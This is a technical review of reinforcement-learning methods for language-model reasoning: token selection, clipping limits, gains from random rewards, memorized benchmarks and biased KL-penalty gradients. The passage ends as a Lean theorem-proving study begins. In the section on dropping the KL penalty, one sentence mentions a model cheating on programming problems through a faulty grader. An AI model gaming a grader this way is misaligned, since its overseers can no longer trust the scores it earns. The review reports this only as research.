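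The researchers tested both methods with 2 and with 16 updates and compared them with DAPO. Countdown is the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, and HiTab consists of questions about tables.

| Task and model | Updates per batch | All tokens (%) | Damping unlikely tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B | 2 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Countdown, 3B | 16 | 74.4 | 57.4 | 73.8 |
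| HiTab, 3B | 2 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| HiTab, 3B | 16 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| HiTab, 7B | 2 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| HiTab, 7B | 16 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 2 | 38.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Mathematics, 7B | 16 | 36.0 | 26.5 | 35.0 |

When the number of updates rose from 2 to 16, damping did worse relative to DAPO in three of the four settings, and entropy selection did better in three. This fits the explanation. But damping beat DAPO in only three of the eight comparisons, and entropy selection in only one, which used 2 updates even though entropy selection should do better with 16. So the number of updates may explain which method does worse, but not why each one originally improved on ordinary training.

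### Noise or useful learning

Advantage Reweighting reduces both noise and useful learning. In the three-token example with $\alpha=0.3$, the noise falls by 25%, measured as the root-mean-square size of the update when the token has no effect on the reward. If A leads to a correct answer and B and C to wrong ones, the average push towards A also falls by about 25%. If only C leads to a correct answer, the push towards C falls by 29%. At this position, Advantage Reweighting therefore does no better than a smaller learning rate would.

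Any benefit has to come from changing the relative weight of positions. Near-certain tokens keep almost their full weight, so they count for relatively more, particularly with AdamW, which largely cancels the overall reduction in the gradient. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) gives a reason to favor near-certain tokens. Among frequent tokens, the most likely were mostly operators, brackets and variable names, where one error can ruin a solution, while the least likely were mostly generic words such as "particular" and "location".

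Although the model usually gets the brackets right, small error rates add up over a long response. If each of 1,000 tokens is right with probability 0.999, the chance that all are right is 37%. Raising the probability to 0.9995 raises that chance to 61%. The exact gradient already accounts for this, so damping can help only if noise from unlikely tokens keeps disturbing the likely ones. In support of this view, Yang and colleagues found that discarding the likely tokens made GRPO much worse on the puzzles.

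Some unlikely tokens are worth learning from, though it is hard to tell which. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) uses a probability cutoff to separate useful ones from noise. In its example, the filter kept "Wait" and "Then" and rejected "We", "also" and "that". Yet Wang and colleagues list "also" among the words that connect steps of reasoning. The same word can be useful in one sentence and noise in another, so a list of good and bad words won't identify the useful tokens.

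*Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) scores each token relative to the other options at its position, using the index $1+\log p_k/H$, where $H$ is the entropy at that position. The index is 0 for a token exactly as surprising as the average draw, close to 1 for a highly predictable token, and very negative for a token far less likely than is typical there. Training uses only tokens that score between −6 and an upper limit of 0.8 to 0.95. In the three-token example, A scores 0.71, B −5.7 and C −11.9, so the method keeps A and B and discards C.

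They compared this with both earlier methods on competition mathematics, making 8 updates per batch.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Damping unlikely tokens (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | Index between limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | 31.2 |

Discarding every token with a probability outside a fixed range of 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the 3B model's accuracy to 16.2%, so low probability alone is a poor sign that a token is noise. Discarding only the extreme tokens like C raised accuracy to 19.1%, and discarding only the predictable ones left it at 18.5%. Most of the gain appeared only when Lv, Zheng and colleagues discarded both kinds, which is hard to explain if the extreme tokens were the main problem. They also chose a different upper limit for each model size. With a limit of 0.9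 for all three, the 3B model still gained 3.3 points over GRPO, but the 1.5B model gained 0.5 and the 7B model 0.1.

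## Clipping limits unlikely tokens more than likely ones

Unlikely tokens have the largest gradients, but they also reach the clipping limit first. PPO and GRPO limit the probability ratio, and the same ratio allows a much smaller change in probability when a token starts low. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token with positive advantage stops getting a gradient once its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.012, or from 0.6 to 0.72. If it starts above 0.83, clipping never stops it, because the limit would be above 1.

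An unlikely token also reaches its limit after a smaller increase in its logit. If the other logits stay fixed, the token with probability 0.01 reaches its limit when its logit rises by 0.18, compared with 0.54 for the token with probability 0.6.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which clipping blocks a small change in probability but allows a much larger one. When a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100, so clipping blocks the change. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is about 19 times as large, but clipping allows it because the ratio is 0.808, just inside the lower limit of 0.8.

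The theory behind PPO requires limiting how far the whole next-token distribution moves. One measure of this is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, or equivalently half the average of $|\rho-1|$ over sampled tokens. PPO instead checks $|\rho-1|$ for each sampled token separately. Qi and colleagues consider this too noisy when most tokens in the vocabulary are very unlikely.

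### DAPO's wider upper limit

DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. Its developers, quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, had noticed that responses to the same question were becoming nearly identical. They argued that the upper limit kept unlikely "exploration" tokens from gaining much probability, while likely tokens could gain it easily.

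Raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 helps unlikely tokens only slightly, since a token with probability 0.01 can now reach 0.0128 instead of 0.012. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BandPO* that no fixed ratio suits both likely and unlikely tokens. Letting a token rise from 0.08 to 0.48 would take an upper limit of 6, which would leave every token above 0.17 with no effective limit, because six times its probability is more than 1.

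Qi and colleagues tested which of DAPO's two clipping limits matters more. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and removed one or both limits for tokens whose probability started below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but the reward later dropped as entropy collapsed. Removing both made learning fast and stable. The results support DAPO's claim that clipping restrains unlikely tokens too much, but suggest that the lower limit needs to be loosened as well as the upper one.

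The upper clipping limit reduces entropy by restricting how much the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise, while the lower limit preserves entropy by keeping those probabilities from falling further.

### Limits on the change in probability

Qi and colleagues propose DPPO, which replaces the limit on the ratio with a limit on the change in probability. The simplest version compares the sampled token's old and new probabilities and stops the gradient if they differ by more than a set amount and the update would push them further apart. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens worked about equally well.

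BandPO starts from a limit $\delta$ on the divergence between the old and new distributions and works out what it allows for each token. If a token's probability moves from $p$ to $q$ and all other tokens keep their relative proportions, the limit for Kullback-Leibler divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le\delta$$

With total variation instead, the condition becomes $|q-p|\le\delta$, the same test as in the simplest version of DPPO. The table shows how high the probability of a token with positive advantage can rise before its gradient stops. The limit of 0.1 on the change in probability is only an example. Li and colleagues also use 0.1 in their illustration, but for the divergence.

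| Probability when sampled | Ordinary clipping | DAPO | Change of at most 0.1 | Divergence of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.000128 | 0.100 | 0.096 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 | 0.110 | 0.128 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.796 |
| 0.9 | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.983 |

In five experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's clipping limits and ended with higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. It also stayed stable where some of the other methods collapsed. Li and colleagues report that BandPO consistently beat both ordinary clipping and DAPO's limits in mathematics tests on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

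*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth et al., 2025), an earlier method, moves the new distribution back to the nearest one within a divergence limit. It improved on clipping by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in programming. A better limit may not explain all of these gains, because TROLL also keeps the gradient for tokens that reach the limit, while clipping discards it.

There is better evidence that clipping is too strict with unlikely tokens than that it is too lenient with likely ones. Qi and colleagues took an unstable method that put no limits on updates and blocked only those that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with negative advantage. This stabilized training, although these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. But ordinary clipping would also block them, since the largest fall it allows is from 1.0 to 0.8, so the experiment doesn't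 show that clipping is too lenient.

### Random rewards that raised test scores

Clipping drew much wider attention after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained models with rewards unrelated to correctness. The paper used GRPO without a KL penalty, sampling 16 responses per question and making eight updates per batch. In one run, each response got a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability.

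Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, before training. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a common wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any response with an answer in a box raised it by 13.8.

Other models gained much less from random rewards. Shao and colleagues trace the difference to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python as part of its solution and then makes up the output because it can't run the code. The table shows how common this was before training and how accurate the responses were with and without code. The next-to-last column gives the accuracy when every response had to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

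| Model | Accuracy (%) | Responses with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) | Accuracy, code forced (%) | Effect of random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 | 64.4 | +21.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 | 60.4 | Slower gains |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 | 22.2 | No clear gain |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 18.6 | Little change |
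| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | – | – | 15.2 | Little change or a loss |

Random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses that used code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have produced about half of the actual gain, raising the overall score to 59.5%. Some of the rest may have come from less repetition, since Qwen2.5-Math models often repeated themselves and a reward that only penalized repetition also improved their scores.

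### How clipping could turn noise into a signal

Without clipping, random rewards produce an average update of zero, even when most of the rewarded answers are correct. This is because most of the penalized answers are then correct too, and the advantages in each group sum to zero.

Clipping upsets this balance once a ratio leaves the allowed range. Above $1+\epsilon$ it removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and below $1-\epsilon$ it does the reverse. If $\mu$ is the average of the advantage with negative values counted as zero, the average gradient for a sampled token is

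$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho<1-\epsilon\\ 0 & \text{if }1-\epsilon\le\rho\le1+\epsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if }\rho>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

Shao and colleagues compare a token with probability 0.85 to one with probability 0.02. The first token's upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push its probability up. Clipping pushes the second token's probability down whenever it exceeds 0.024. They conclude that clipping favours whatever the model already tends to do.

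Looking at one token at a time exaggerates the effect. Suppose the token at 0.85 has a single alternative, at 0.15. If the likely token rises above 0.88, the alternative falls below its lower limit of 0.12, and clipping pushes it back up. If the likely token falls below 0.82, the alternative rises above its upper limit of 0.18, and clipping pushes it back down. Clipping therefore pulls the likely token back after either a rise or a fall. The pull on the logits is proportional to the product of the two probabilities, which is 0.106 when the likely token is at 0.88 and 0.148 when it is at 0.82, so the likely token returns more slowly from a rise than from a fall. This still leaves a weak drift towards the likely token.

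Shao and colleagues tested this directly by removing clipping in three ways. They either switched it off in the code or made only one update per batch, by enlarging the update or by sampling fewer responses. Over several random seeds, the runs with clipping improved consistently, while those without it did not improve on average. But the runs with one update per batch made only an eighth as many updates. The runs with clipping switched off in the code varied widely, and some reached high accuracy by chance.

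The gains also appeared when only one response in a thousand got a reward. At that rate, about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses would contain a reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 questions. With so few rewards, chance could strongly influence a single run.

### Memorized problems and a poor prompt

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Reasoning or Memorization?*, 2025) suspected that the Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none of the problems word for word and answered 2.0% correctly.

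Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on them with correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, until it did better than the best of 16 samples from the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable gain.

This is good evidence that memorization contributed to the MATH-500 gains, but not that it explains all of them. Long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in other ways, and the habits that help with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which it couldn't have done by recalling answers alone. But the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' release. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random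 rewards activate shortcuts to memorized answers, and identifies the layers involved.

The starting score was also unusually low. Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's default prompt. When they replaced it with meaningless Latin placeholder text, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training, close to the 70.8% that the model reached with random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the standard formatting around a question, raised the untrained model's score to about the level it reached through training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

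### Experiments with the opposite result

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards could considerably raise or lower performance under PPO and GRPO, so the gains are unreliable. Performance stayed flat with RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline, and with REBEL. On a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while REINFORCE did not. This supports the view that the algorithm causes the drift, but it does not isolate the effect of clipping, because GRPO also differs from REINFORCE in other ways.

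Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) challenged the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues, and got almost the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training.

They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is not decisive on its own, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards. The total effect of random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while that of a steady push grows in proportion to the number of updates. A steady push 17 times smaller would catch up after about 290 updates, so the training runs are better evidence than the calculation.

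Clipping did change entropy, which fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. Chen and colleagues show why entropy can rise without clipping. In a simplified choice between two options, random rewards raise entropy on average if one option has a probability above about 0.82, and lower it otherwise. Language models often assign a much higher probability than that to a single next token.

Accuracy improved in some runs where entropy fell and in others where it rose, so lower entropy can't fully explain the improvement. The effect of lower entropy may depend on what the model already does. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on a harder set of problems that it mostly got wrong, random rewards with clipping gave no meaningful improvement.

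Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family, in QwQ-32B and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, the Llama model's score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but exploding gradients ruined the model at around step 150. With clipping, it made comparable gains. The much weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve as much, even though it may also have seen the test problems.

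They take this as evidence that model strength matters more than memorization. But they note that both the Llama base model and its teacher show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so the example doesn't rule out memorization.

Their explanation for why stronger models do better is that random rewards do less damage when more answers are correct. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, random rewards reduce the advantage of the correct responses by an average of $n(G-n)/G$ compared with accurate grading. But this loss is 3 whether a group of 16 has 12 correct answers or 4, and in both cases the remaining advantage of the correct answers averages zero. The formula may help explain why scores fluctuate most when about half the answers are correct, but not why they rise.

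### Which claims survive

Three groups have now found that random rewards raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Most of the gain seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had, since changing the prompt raises the score nearly as much. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues accept that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

The evidence also supports the claim that clipping lowers entropy. Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of sampled tokens rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, which fits the entropy measurements of Chen and colleagues. This loss of variety can lower pass@N even when accuracy improves.

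It is much less certain that clipping *causes* the gains in accuracy. This claim remains in the revised paper, but the two sets of runs without clipping produced conflicting results, and the groups that ran them used different prompts and possibly different software. More runs with the same prompt and number of updates could settle the question. Models other than Qwen also benefit, and memorization is still a likely contributor wherever a model's training data included the test.

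The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at ICML 2026 recommends testing new rewards on several model families and including random rewards as a control. This advice holds regardless of why random rewards raise accuracy. If a new reward raises accuracy by 20 points and a random one raises it by 21, the experiment provides no evidence that the new reward taught the model anything.

### When sampling and training software disagree

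Clipping also depends on measuring the ratio accurately. Trainers usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Even with identical parameters, the two can give slightly different probabilities because they do the arithmetic differently.

These differences affect the ratios of unlikely tokens most. If the two programs' logits for a token differ by 0.1, the ratio before any training is about 1.10 for a token with probability 0.01 but only 1.01 for one with probability 0.9. A difference of 0.2 already puts the unlikely token's ratio above the upper limit of 1.2. The absolute errors in probability are small for both tokens, so a limit on the change in probability is much less sensitive to these differences. Qi and colleagues measured the same pattern in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

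A common workaround is to recompute the old probabilities with the training software, so that every ratio starts at exactly 1. This hides the disagreement between the two programs without removing it, because the responses still came from the sampling program. When Qi and colleagues changed DPPO to measure from the recomputed probabilities, the gap between the programs grew and training collapsed. Training stayed stable when DPPO measured from the original sampling probabilities, which also avoids the recomputation and can reduce training compute by about 25%.

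Capping large ratios, another common way to reduce noise, made training less stable in their experiments. They suspect that the cap mostly weakens the gradients of unlikely tokens, as clipping does.

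## KL penalties with the wrong gradient

The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference model, which is usually the policy as it was before training, while clipping keeps it near the policy that generated the samples. GRPO's formula penalizes $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]$, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over tokens drawn from the policy. An exact calculation needs both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. Vocabularies typically have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, according to Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), so most trainers save memory by estimating the divergence from the sampled token alone. GRPO's estimate equals the divergence on average, but the gradient of that estimate does not, on average, equal the gradient of the divergence.

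### Three estimates from one token

The usual estimates come from a blog post, Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). If $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token, they are

$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

Suppose the policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.55 and 0.45. The true KL divergence is 0.00503. $k_1$ is −0.095 for the first token and +0.105 for the second. These average to the true value, but each is about 20 times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign. $k_3$ is 0.0047 and 0.0054, which also average to the true value. $k_2$ averages 0.00505, so it is slightly biased.

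Of the three estimators, $k_3$ clearly gives the best estimate of the KL value here. But *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL term's purpose in training is to supply a gradient, so an estimator shouldn't be chosen by how well it estimates the value.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

The average of an estimate $k$ depends on the policy in two ways. The policy's parameters affect the value of $k$ for each token, and also how often each token comes up. The product rule and the score identity give one term for each:

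$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta]$$

Tang and Munos (2025) point out in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that training software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so putting $k$ in the loss and differentiating it produces only the first term. Subtracting $k$ from the reward as a plain number produces only the second.

Each choice multiplies the sampled token's score by a weight. The table shows the weights for a token that is 100 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and for one that is 100 times less likely. A positive weight lowers the token's probability, because the trainer subtracts the penalty. The last column is for fresh samples.

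| Estimate and place | 100 times likelier | 100 times less likely | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | +4.6 | −4.6 | Correct |
| $k_1$ in the loss | +1 | +1 | Zero |
| $k_2$ in the loss | +4.6 | −4.6 | Correct |
| $k_3$ in the loss | +0.99 | −99 | That of $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$ |
| $k_3$ in the reward | +3.6 | +94.4 | Correct gradient minus that of $D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$ |

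The gradient of $k_1$ is the score, which has mean zero when the samples come from the current policy, so putting $k_1$ in the loss doesn't hold the policy near the reference model. It has the same effect as subtracting $\beta$ from every token's advantage, which only adds noise. With stale samples, the mean is no longer zero, and the term pushes the policy away from the one that generated them.

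GRPO originally put $k_3$ in the loss. Its gradient is $(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, with the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[(1-u)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$$

where $y$ runs over the possible next tokens. The two models have swapped places. (Most papers call the divergence GRPO intended "reverse" and this one "forward", but Tang and Munos use "reverse" for this one.)

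Tang and Munos call the remaining restraint incidental. It comes entirely from the $u-1$ term in $k_3$, which is there to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the KL estimate unbiased but scales the restraint by the same amount.

### What the swapped divergence does

With $k_3$ in the loss, the weight on a promoted token never exceeds 1, however far its probability has risen, whereas the correct weight keeps growing with the logarithm of the probability ratio. At *DeepSeekMath*'s setting of $\beta=0.04$, the $k_3$ penalty therefore reduces an advantage of +1 by at most 0.04. For suppressed tokens, the $k_3$ weight is larger in magnitude than the correct one and grows without limit.

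The policy seldom samples a token it has suppressed, so the average effect is less extreme than −99. Suppose the reference model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.895, and the policy now gives them 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499. The correct gradient pushes the first token's logit down by 1.30 on average and the second's up by 0.007. With $k_3$ in the loss, these averages are 0.50 and 0.099. The penalty therefore restrains the promoted token less than half as strongly as it should and pulls the suppressed one back 15 times as strongly as it should. That pull is also very noisy because the suppressed token appears only once in a thousand draws on average.

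The two penalties also lead to different optimal policies. The intended one leads to the optimum given earlier, the reference probability times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled. For the swapped one, Tang and Munos give $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\lambda-R)$, where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a question has one correct answer, which has a probability of 1% under the reference model, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for anything else. With $\beta=1$, the correct answer's probability rises to 2.7% under the intended penalty and 10% under the swapped one. With $\beta=0.1$, it rises to 99.6% and 90.1%. So the swapped penalty allows a larger shift from the reference model when $\beta$ is large, but keeps more probability on wrong answers when $\beta$ is small.

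The difference may not matter in practice while the policy stays close to the reference model, because the two divergences are then nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, both gradients gave about the same reward at a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the divergence alone. These models started far apart, and $k_3$ in the loss made little progress while the correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence.

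#### Later tokens

Even $k_2$ in the loss gives the correct gradient only for the divergence at each position taken separately. A token also changes the text that follows it, and therefore the divergence at later positions. With $k_1$ in the reward, each token's weight includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, as the gradient of the whole response's divergence requires. In the imitation experiment, including later tokens reduced the divergence faster.

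Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend leaving them out for reasoning and agent tasks, where responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method that penalizes whole responses, averaged 10.6% over seven datasets, while GRPO averaged 31.2%.

### A Comedy of Estimators

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1, using fresh samples, five responses per question and a leave-one-out baseline.

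Using $k_3$ in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every value of $\beta$. The table suggests why. Because $k_3$ is never negative, it lowers the reward for any deviation from the reference model, so a token that is already too unlikely becomes even less likely. Close to the reference model, the two gradients in the last row nearly cancel, so the penalty hardly restrains the policy there either.

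Training with $k_1$ in the loss should have behaved like training without a penalty, and in some runs it did. Other runs became unstable, including Qwen's at $\beta=1$ and Llama's at every value of $\beta$ except 0.1. Shah and colleagues suggest that the added noise is responsible. That is easy to believe at $\beta=1$, since subtracting 1 from every advantage leaves almost no sampled token with a positive advantage. But Llama was unstable at 0.05 and not at 0.1, which looks more like chance.

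The other two configurations, $k_3$ in the loss and $k_1$ in the reward, were both stable, and $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, its scores averaged 6% higher in relative terms on two sets of mathematics problems, and were 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% in mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

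These comparisons used the same $\beta$ for both configurations, which doesn't make the penalties equally strong. Accuracy rose in both as $\beta$ fell, and 0.05 was the lowest value compared, so some of the gap could come from a difference in strength. Shah and colleagues also measured entropy and the swapped divergence during training, but neither explained the gap.

A further test put $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which supplies both terms of the product rule and so gives the correct gradient. This also beat $k_3$ in the loss alone and did best of all on the science questions, even though $k_3$ in the reward alone had ruined training.

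### Corrected estimators

A trainer can get both terms from a single expression in the loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, noticed that GRPO multiplies the advantage by the probability ratio $\rho$ but leaves the ratio out of the penalty. Their correction is to use $\rho\,k_3$. The gradient is then

$$\nabla(\rho\,k_3)=\rho\,\big[k_3+(1-u)\big]\nabla\log\pi_\theta=\rho\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$$

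At the first update $\rho$ is 1, but its gradient is not zero and supplies the missing term. The weights for the two tokens in the table become $3.6+0.99=4.6$ and $94.4-99=-4.6$. In later updates, $\rho$ also corrects for the token having been sampled from the old policy.

DeepSeek, whose researchers introduced GRPO, adopted this form for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). According to the model's report, the original $k_3$ gives unbounded weights to suppressed tokens, and the resulting noisy updates build up and degrade later samples. DeepSeek also made several other changes to stabilize training, so the model's results don't show how much this one helped.

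Zhang and Ba achieve the same with $k_1$. They treat its value as a constant and multiply it by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of itself, a factor that always equals 1 but has the score as its gradient. They also propose computing the divergence exactly for the most likely tokens, 32 in their main runs, and estimating the rest from one extra sampled token. In the search experiment they replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's own parameters, then varied the penalty:

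| Penalty | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference model | 31.2 |
| $k_3$ in the loss, moving reference | 34.8 |
| Intended divergence, mostly exact | 36.4 |
| Swapped divergence, mostly exact | 42.3 |

The swapped divergence did best, even though it wasn't the intended one. It scored 42.3%, against 34.8% for $k_3$ in the loss. Since $k_3$ in the loss already follows the swapped divergence's gradient on average, the improvement must come from less noise, not less bias. The intended divergence did about as well, at 42.5%, when Zhang and Ba added a term that moves probability from the likely tokens to the rest. They think the swapped divergence helps by keeping entropy higher.

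Noise is an even bigger problem when $u$ is the ratio for a whole response. If the model being trained makes each of 500 tokens 1% less likely than the reference model does, $u$ is about 152, so $k_3$ in the loss gives a weight of −151 where the correct one is −5. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, trained models that write by filling in masked text over several passes, and had to treat each response as one action. On Sudoku, training with $k_3$ stagnated and training with $k_1$ collapsed, while training with $k_2$ was stable and earned the highest reward.

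#### A penalty in the reward can upset GRPO

Shah and colleagues recommend $k_1$ in the reward as the default, but their main experiments did not use GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that training collapsed on all three of their Qwen3 models when they subtracted the penalty from the reward before that division. The penalty then changes the group's mean and standard deviation, so it also changes how strongly training reinforces correct answers.

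FRPO computes the advantages from the original rewards, then subtracts $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end of the response. The table gives pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | No penalty (%) | Penalty in the loss (%) | FRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
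| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO was far ahead on the largest model but behind the ordinary penalty on the mid-sized one. Yao and colleagues also found that the intended divergence worked better than the swapped one, whereas Zhang and Ba found the opposite. Yao and colleagues suspect that the swapped divergence keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics.

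### Training without the penalty

Many reasoning runs that get their reward from an automatic check avoid the problem by dropping the penalty, as Dr. GRPO and DAPO do. This also saves the memory needed for a reference model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, and the run without a penalty did best.

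But an automatic check covers only the final answer, and a KL penalty can limit side effects that the check misses. For example, a penalty stopped one model from cheating on programming problems with a faulty grader. Zhang and Ba needed a small penalty to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, dropping the penalty lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 9 points.

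The penalty can also help when samples are stale. Shah and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on Countdown while generation ran up to 5, 10 or 20 updates behind training. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss kept it stable with $\beta$ at only 0.005, even though both give biased gradients when samples are stale.

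## Rare correct proofs that training fails to reinforce

Training can raise a policy's average accuracy and still lose correct answers that the policy used to find. The loss shows up in pass@N, the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is correct. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied this loss in a model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of a proof. Pass@N is especially important here because a user can sample hundreds of attempts and use the checker to find a valid one.

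DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which could already prove many theorems, was then trained with GRPO on about 9,600 more, with 32 attempts sampled for each. Nearly all the theorems came from problems for which an earlier search, which used a great deal of compute, had found proofs. Each theorem was used once. An attempt earned 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise, so neither lucky guesses nor the quirks of a reward model affected the reward.

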